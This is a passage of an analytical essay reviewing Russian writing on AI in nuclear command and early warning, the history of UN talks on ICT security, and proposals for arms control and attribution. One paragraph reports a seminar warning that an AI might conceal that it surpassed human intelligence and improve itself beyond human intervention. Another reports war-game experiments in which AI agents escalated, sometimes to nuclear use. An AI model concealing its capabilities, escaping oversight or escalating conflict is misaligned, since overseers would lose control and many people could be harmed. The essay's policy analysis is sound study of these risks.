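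They find a precedent in June 2025, when Ukraine attacked Russian long-range bombers and Israel struck Iranian missile and nuclear sites, in both cases partly with weapons activated close to their targets. These attacks show that an attacker can overcome the problem of flight time without a faster missile. The attacks provide much less evidence about tracking, since a bomber parked on an airfield is far easier to find than a launcher in a forest or a submarine at sea.

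The paper also lists several stabilising uses to set against this danger. AI could sift raw intelligence for signs that an enemy is preparing a surprise attack, and plan patrols that keep launchers, aircraft and submarines away from threats. Autonomous command systems could ensure that launch orders reach the forces under any conditions, and AI on board missiles could help them evade defences. All four uses would make it harder to disarm a country in a first strike, and so reduce the incentive to attempt one.

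A country can't easily acquire the stabilising capabilities of military AI without the destabilising ones. Software that detects an enemy's preparations to attack can also find the enemy's mobile missiles. Russia might feel safer with missiles that evade American defences, but American planners would think those missiles improve Russia's ability to strike first. A system that reliably delivers launch orders would also deliver an authorised order given in error.

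### Human control of nuclear decisions

The Biden administration tried to win international agreement that humans must keep meaningful control over AI, above all in nuclear command. Romashkina and Stefanovich object that the administration did not consider all the possible consequences of AI in the nuclear field, but they don't name one it missed.

Stefanovich (2025) is blunter in his own article, *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization*, which calls the American effort "rather cynical" because the United States was itself interested in using AI in its nuclear forces and was hiring private companies to install it. This isn't much of a contradiction, because a government can use AI to analyse radar data and still insist that a person decides whether to launch. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, quotes military experts from a Russian defence ministry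 research centre who recommended the same combination in 2021, with AI supporting decisions on using strategic nuclear forces and officials keeping the final say.

Stefanovich makes a better argument in a footnote, where he observes that humans often approve what AI suggests and cites Israel's use of Lavender. A promise of human control means little if the human has a minute to decide and no independent information. Neither he nor Romashkina develops this point for nuclear weapons, although it follows directly from their account of the Gospel.

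They quote Sergei Karakaev, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, on the Russian position. He said in December 2024 that replacing humans in the decision to use nuclear weapons "is currently inappropriate", which leaves open the possibility that the position will change. In English they present this remark from a newspaper interview as a statement "at the conceptual level", which makes it sound like doctrine. Their Russian wording more accurately attributes it to a high military level. They also cite Russia's 2024 principles on nuclear deterrence, under which the president decides on nuclear use. They write that China has supported human control over that decision in general terms but has not published a detailed position on AI and strategic stability.

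Governments went somewhat further in November 2026, at least in words. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that President Trump and President Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This covers far more than nuclear launches, but Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work. The standard is also low, since an Israeli officer who approves a target after a few seconds would count as "involved".

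Russia has been less willing to accept limits. UN talks on autonomous weapons ended that month with a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). CNA (2026) reports that opposition from arms producers, including Russia and the United States, weakened the agreement, which leaves open whether the rules will be binding. A few days later, a UN General Assembly committee voted 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions, to approve a Russian draft resolution on governing AI. The draft leaves out military uses, according to Kommersant (2026).

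### Trust in the machines

Romashkina's earlier texts treat AI mainly as another system that can be attacked, and such an attack would make a launch on false information more likely. Her chapter with Stefanovich presents AI in early warning and command systems as a possible source of stability. Romashkina and Stefanovich don't reconcile the two views, and in discussing nuclear forces they never consider what would happen if an enemy corrupted an AI system's training data or fed its sensors convincing false data.

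They could have drawn on their own 2023 book for it, where Markov argued that nobody can trust a program without reading its source code. Neural networks make this problem worse, because their behaviour depends on huge numbers of values learned from data, which an inspector can't read like ordinary code. The data are also a weakness, because no country has records of a real nuclear missile attack, so developers of warning software have to rely on tests and simulations.

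The co-author, Stefanovich, may have contributed to the change of view. Several passages on nuclear forces closely follow his 2025 article, including the Anduril example, the complaint about Biden and the summary of China's position. He argues there that no new technology is strictly stabilising or destabilising, since much depends on how a country uses it and almost any move provokes a countermove. He also uses the narrow Cold War definition of stability, under which safer patrol routes are a clear gain. Under Romashkina's wider definition, a new source of computer error could cancel out that gain.

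He also makes more specific proposals for states. He thinks they should be more open about how a decision passes between the operator and the weapon, and about how officers use decision-support software in early warning systems. Since agreed rules are unlikely soon, he suggests that each country declare on its own which uses of new technology it considers acceptable and what would lead to rapid escalation. An opponent couldn't easily verify these declarations, but they might prevent some misunderstandings in a crisis.

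Romashkina and Stefanovich don't discuss the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI, although specialists in Moscow were discussing it as the volume neared publication. At a seminar that PIR Center (2025) held with MGIMO in December 2025, Yulia Tseshkovskaya of the center's advisory board warned that a system might hide that it had surpassed human intelligence, then improve itself faster than people could intervene. She also said that nobody has solved how to align AI with human values. Tseshkovskaya was summarising a debate rather than presenting new evidence. The omission still matters to the chapter's argument, because an autonomous command system adds to stability only if it reliably does what its owners intend.

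Zatsepina is more pessimistic about AI in nuclear decisions than the two Russian authors, but accepts that most of the benefits they describe are possible in theory. But these benefits depend on transparent algorithms, agreed procedures and mutual trust, which nuclear rivals seldom have. Russia and the West also mean different things by deterrence. The Russian word, *sderzhivanie*, suggests actively holding an opponent back, whereas the English one suggests threatening a response. Zatsepina worries that AI built on one side's assumptions would misread the other side's signals, and that leaders in a hurry would believe it. In one experiment that Zatsepina cites, AI agents playing war games tended to escalate and sometimes used nuclear weapons. However, war games are highly simplified. Zatsepina also does not claim to know how far Russia has put AI into its nuclear systems.

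The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the conditions for safe use can be met. Romashkina and Stefanovich's hopeful conclusion depends on international oversight or at least cooperation, yet they also complain that official dialogue is slow and that national positions are too vague. Some benefits don't require cooperation, since a country can plan safer submarine patrols by itself. Cooperation matters most for limiting the use of AI to find the other side's missiles. It is also especially hard to arrange there, because it is harder for inspectors to tell whether a rival's image-recognition software is meant to detect attacks or find targets than to count launchers.

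## The record of UN talks and the proposals drawn from it

States have been discussing limits on the hostile use of ICT since 1998. In chapter 1 of the book she wrote with colleagues, Romashkina presents these talks as a Russian initiative that the United States repeatedly held back. In 1998, Russia asked the United States to join it in calling for a ban on developing, producing and using "information weapons". The two presidents instead signed a statement about encouraging the good effects of the information revolution and reducing the bad ones.

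Russia then sent a draft resolution to the UN General Assembly, which adopted a weaker version that December without a vote. The final text had no prohibition, no definition of an information weapon and no mention of military use. It also lacked a passage comparing the effects of such weapons with those of weapons of mass destruction. Romashkina thinks this passage could have let states model ICT controls on the existing regimes for weapons of mass destruction.

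Most of the later work took place in six Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs), which needed consensus to issue a report, and in the Open-ended Working Group (OEWG).

| Forum | Members | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GGE, 2004–2005 | 15 | No substantive report |
| GGE, 2009–2010 | 15 | Report recognising military use of ICT as a threat |
| GGE, 2012–2013 | 15 | Report applying existing international law to ICT |
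| GGE, 2014–2015 | 20 | Report with 11 voluntary norms |
| GGE, 2016–2017 | 25 | No report |
| OEWG, 2019–2021 | All UN members | Report, March 2021 |
| GGE, 2019–2021 | 25 | Report, mid-2021 |

The first group failed because Russia, China, Brazil and several others wanted to discuss military uses of ICT, while the United States, Britain, Germany and France wanted to discuss only crime and terrorism. The American position softened after Barack Obama took office. In 2010 the experts agreed that states were developing ICT for warfare and intelligence.

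Romashkina considers the 2015 report the most substantive. In it, the experts said that attacks on critical infrastructure had already happened, which she plausibly connects with the sabotage of Iran's nuclear facilities. But she misreads the main result when she writes that paragraph 12 adopted the "Rules of Conduct", a code that Russia, China and four Central Asian states had sent to the UN that January. The experts only noted that proposal. In the next paragraph they set out 11 norms of their own, which they called voluntary and non-binding.

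Romashkina also writes that accusations of Russian interference in the American election kept Presidents Trump and Putin from meeting in 2017. But they met in Hamburg that July, and Trump said afterwards that they had discussed a joint cybersecurity unit. He dropped the idea within a day, after an outcry in Washington. She is probably right, though, that the accusations made an agreement harder.

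In December 2021 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution that Russia and the United States had co-sponsored. Romashkina credits Russia with the initiative and says the resolution followed a decision to merge the GGE and the OEWG. But the GGE had already finished its work, and a year earlier the Assembly had created a new five-year OEWG, which the United States had voted against but was now joining.

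That OEWG kept meeting through the war in Ukraine. In July 2025 its members agreed by consensus to replace it with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, which has yearly plenary sessions, two thematic groups and a review every five years. This gave Russia a permanent UN forum but no treaty. Romashkina's 2026 chapter with Stefanovich, which is about AI, doesn't mention the Global Mechanism.

### What the votes measure

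Romashkina lists the votes on Russia's yearly resolutions. In 2005 the Assembly approved the resolution by 177 to 1, and the United States remained the only opponent until 2008. For 2016 her table shows 181 votes in favour and no abstentions, but she writes in the text that Ukraine abstained, and the UN record confirms this.

For the 2018 vote on Russia's proposal for the first OEWG, her table lists 119 in favour, 45 against and 14 abstentions. It names only 41 of the opponents, and the UN recorded 46 votes against. The figure of 45 probably comes from the earlier vote in the First Committee, which handles disarmament. In 2019 the result was 129 to 6, with 45 abstentions.

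The table makes Russia's position look stronger than it was because it leaves out the rival American resolutions. Seventeen days after the 2018 vote, the Assembly approved an American proposal for another GGE by 138 to 12. The UN has 193 members, so at least 64 must have voted for both. In 2019 most Western states moved from opposing the Russian text to abstaining, while the number in favour grew by only ten. Governments were also voting for talks and voluntary norms, so the votes are weak evidence of how many would accept a binding ban.

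### Binding rules, content and self-defence

Russia wants a UN convention on information security. In *Формирование международного режима в области информационной безопасности* ("The formation of an international regime in the field of information security"), Sergey Shitkov, Tatiana Polyakova and Aleksandr Smirnov (2025) argue that voluntary norms help states know what to expect from each other, but lack the legitimacy of a treaty. They accuse Washington of avoiding binding texts because it wants no limits on its own propaganda. In Romashkina's milder account, the Americans want to gain practical experience with incidents first.

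Western governments reply that binding rules already exist. In 2013 the experts, including the Russian one, agreed that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies to ICT. These governments argue that a new treaty could take many years to negotiate and might suggest that states were free to do as they liked in the meantime. Romashkina treats the 2013 result as a shortfall because the experts didn't agree on any additional law.

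In their 2015 report, the experts advised states not to damage each other's critical infrastructure. Five months later, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States has since charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Romashkina's history of the talks mentions the attacks on Iran but not this one. A government that ignores a norm might also ignore a treaty, though a treaty would give the victim a stronger legal complaint.

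The Russian position has not been entirely consistent. In her paper for the Stimson Center, Romashkina reports that in 2021 the Russian foreign ministry thought it premature to discuss binding agreements with the United States on ICT and strategic stability, because nobody had experience of drafting them. This is close to the American argument at the UN. Western states have not rejected every treaty either. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a convention on cybercrime, which Russia had first proposed. The convention carries out only the part of Russia's 1998 programme on crime.

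The dispute over content is harder to settle. The 2015 code would have states promise not to use ICT to undermine the political, economic or social stability of other countries. That promise is as broad as the Russian idea of information security, and Western states fear that it would justify censorship. They also object to some foreign messages, as the American response to Russian election interference showed, but a government can punish a covert foreign campaign without accepting a general rule against destabilising speech.

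The 2017 talks broke down largely over self-defence. Under the UN Charter, a state may use force in self-defence if it suffers an "armed attack". In a 2011 submission to the UN, the United States wrote that disruptive activity in cyberspace could sometimes amount to an armed attack. Romashkina quotes this as progress because the United States was acknowledging a military danger, but the statement also implies a right to respond with force. Cuba denied that a cyberattack could be an armed attack, and Russia objected to states naming a culprit without evidence. The American expert, Michele Markoff, replied that governments unwilling to affirm these rules seemed to believe they could act in cyberspace without limits.

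Romashkina describes the Russian aim as preventing conflict and the American aim as legalising and regulating it. This is unfair to the Western position, because rules on how to fight don't give anyone permission to start a war. In 2021 the experts in the UN talks agreed that humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict, and that recalling its principles does not legitimise or encourage conflict.

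Romashkina's example of the danger is an Israeli air strike in Gaza in May 2019 on a building that Israel said Hamas was using for cyber operations. She calls the strike preventive, while Markov, in the same book, calls it a response. The Israeli military said it had already stopped the hackers electronically before it bombed the building. Israel and armed groups in Gaza were already fighting heavily, with hundreds of rockets fired at Israel that weekend. The strike shows that a government will bomb hackers during a war, but it does not show that a cyberattack in peacetime would lead to war.

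Romashkina's account of all three disputes closely follows the Russian government's. She relies on "Russian participants" to explain what the talks achieved, and cites no Western participant's account of the 2017 failure. She writes that in 2022 the United States withdrew from its cyber agreements with Russia "under the pretext" of the "special military operation" in Ukraine. Her chronology is still useful, because much of it comes from UN documents that readers can check.

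### An arms control regime for ICT

In her article for the Russian International Affairs Council, Romashkina proposes a regime made up of statements, commitments, agreements and treaties. It could include:

- a ban on ICT attacks against certain targets, mainly military ones
- limits on offensive ICT capabilities, or their renunciation
- ICT arms control measures, which the 2023 book specifies as controls on the spread of such weapons
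- international norms for preventing and stopping cyber conflicts
- a convention against the harmful use of ICT in the nuclear sphere

The emphasis on military targets is unusual, since the laws of war mostly protect civilians and allow attacks on military sites. A general ban would forbid an army to jam or hack an enemy's air defence network but still let it bomb that network. The argument for a ban is much stronger for nuclear command and early warning systems, because interfering with them could lead to a launch that neither side wants.

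Romashkina thinks that Russia, the United States and China should first agree on what strategic stability means, how dangerous ICT threats are, and how to estimate the probability of deliberate and accidental attacks. They also need to understand clearly how each would respond if it detected an attack on its nuclear forces. She hopes these steps could become the basis of an ICT deterrence policy, as happened with nuclear weapons in the Cold War.

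The unsigned conclusion of the 2023 book proposes a more specific version, in which foreign ministries would agree on lists of critical nuclear infrastructure and any attempt to interfere with a listed item would count as an attempted disarming strike, "with appropriate consequences for the attacking party". It also suggests that the five recognised nuclear powers could add a section on ICT threats to their shared glossary of nuclear terms.

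A list would make the limits clearer, but an attacker could also use it to learn what matters most. It also rests on an idea Russia resisted in 2017, that a state may retaliate with force against an ICT attack, and here the retaliation might be nuclear. Romashkina and her colleagues don't explain how the victim would identify the attacker before retaliating.

Romashkina also makes a modest proposal for finding common ground. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research has a portal where states can publish their views on how international law applies to ICT. She suggests using machine learning to compare these texts, then checking them against what officials and experts say at conferences, where they may raise concerns left out of the official texts. This would cost little and wouldn't require any state to disarm. But software can only compare what governments choose to say, and the main disagreements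 are already well known.

### The case for renewed dialogue

The Stimson Center published Romashkina's paper in February 2022, when the prospects for US-Russian talks still looked fairly good. Presidents Biden and Putin had started a dialogue on strategic stability in June 2021, and their officials had set up two working groups. The two countries had also held consultations on cybersecurity five times, separately from this dialogue. Russia's ambassador in Washington reported "small but concrete results" against hackers.

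The Americans were mainly concerned with criminal ransomware attacks on companies. Russia was willing to discuss those but also wanted to discuss attacks on military command systems. Romashkina wanted a document in which each state would make a political commitment not to attack the other's strategic control systems. This would be less than a treaty but would reduce the risk of a launch authorised in error.

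Romashkina also disagrees with analysts who think new technology has made arms control treaties obsolete. Some of them would replace negotiated limits with broad discussions among many states, while others would accept unrestricted military competition, which she calls a direct path to disaster. She argues that negotiators cannot bring every new weapon under control at once, but can add new weapons later if they keep the existing process going.

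Russia invaded Ukraine the same month, and the United States suspended the stability talks. The title of the *International Affairs* article that IMEMO announced suggests that in August 2024 Romashkina still favoured resuming them.

### Measures for AI

In their chapter in the annual review by Bogdanov and colleagues, Romashkina and Stefanovich list confidence-building measures for AI in nuclear forces. Four come from a 2023 report by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank: formally renouncing AI in certain weapons, strengthening crisis communications between nuclear powers, developing norms of responsible behaviour, and creating educational programmes. Romashkina and Stefanovich call these the proposals of "individual experts" and don't say which they support.

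Better crisis communications would help most directly with false alarms, because leaders who see missiles on a screen could ask the other side before responding. The United States and Russia set a precedent in 2013, when they agreed to use their existing nuclear risk reduction centres, and a direct line between the White House and the Kremlin, for serious ICT incidents. Such a line must keep working during an attack, and leaders must trust what they hear on it.

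Romashkina and Stefanovich propose a multilateral dialogue in which states would exchange good practice in adding AI and other new technology to strategic weapons, explain how they perceive each other's use of such technology, and agree on terms. The aim is modest because, according to the review's preface, AI does not lend itself to traditional arms control. Because official talks move slowly, the two authors assign a special role to scientists and other experts.

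States might share ways of testing a warning system for false alarms, since each is safer if the other's system works. They have much less reason to share anything that would make an opponent's missiles more effective. The chapter doesn't say how to tell these two kinds of good practice apart.

### Attribution and verification

Arbatov's foreword to the 2023 book raises some of the strongest doubts about the proposed regime. He thinks it is hardly realistic to expect specific agreements limiting the use of ICT in the foreseeable future. He notes that implementing the 2021 OEWG report is voluntary and that the report is very far from what states do in secret. He also sees no clear way at present to extend arms control to cyberweapons. Still, he wants diplomats and experts to keep talking, and warns that giving up traditional nuclear arms control would rule out constructive work on ICT altogether.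 That warning has become more serious since New START expired.

Any ban on attacks depends on finding out who broke it. In section 4.3, Markov distinguishes technical attribution, which identifies the source of an attack, from legal attribution, which assigns responsibility. In one model he describes, investigators ask how the attack worked, how the attackers organised it and what they wanted, then decide whether to publish their findings. They examine the code, the servers that controlled it, traces left by the programmers and intelligence from other sources. Attackers can hide behind rented computers or plant evidence that points to someone else.

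The cyberattack on the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea shows that attribution is difficult but possible. The malware contained clues that suggested North Korean hackers, but researchers at the Russian company Kaspersky found that the clues were forged. The United States charged Russian military intelligence officers in 2020, more than two years later. Russia denies involvement. Evidence that arrives after months can support sanctions or a complaint under a treaty, but leaders facing an apparent missile attack have only minutes.

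Markov argues that attribution mostly serves the interests of the United States and its allies. American organisations publish about 90% of the reports he counted, and China, Russia, Iran and North Korea dominate the lists of accused countries. This is a fair reason for caution, but either bias or real differences in how often countries attack could produce these figures. The lists also aren't as one-sided as he suggests, since his table includes South Korea and Turkey, both American allies.

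He also cites a US government statement as an admission that there was no evidence of Russian cyberattacks on US elections. The statement was about the 2020 election. Officials had found no evidence that foreign governments changed votes, but they reported that Russian and Iranian campaigns had broken into networks that handled some election functions.

Markov proposes international monitoring under agreed rules. That could help with attribution, but not much with limits on offensive capabilities, a problem the book mentions only in passing. Inspectors can count missile silos, and a missile still works after they have seen it. Software can be copied in seconds and hidden on a pocket-sized device. If a state showed inspectors an attack program, its opponents could fix the flaw the program exploited, and the program would become useless. Such programs also have legitimate uses in testing a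 country's own defences. A ban on attacking nuclear command systems is therefore more practical than a limit on attack software, because the victim can at least look for intruders in its own networks.

Romashkina accepts that verification "may seem insoluble" now, but she again argues that shared vulnerability, which is greatest in the most digitally developed countries, will push the powers to compromise, as crises have in the past. In an abstract for her 2023 article on cyberweapons, she calls on the great powers to act before conflict in the information space grows into a global war.

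The Cuban missile crisis supports her argument. Within a year of it, Washington and Moscow had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Fear of war gave them a reason to compromise, but they left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. Vulnerability can also have the opposite effect. In their introduction, Romashkina and her colleagues describe advanced states secretly preparing access to each other's critical infrastructure so that they can attack it if necessary. The war in Ukraine has been a long and dangerous crisis since 2022, but Russia and the United States have not yet agreed to keep such intrusions out of their nuclear command systems.
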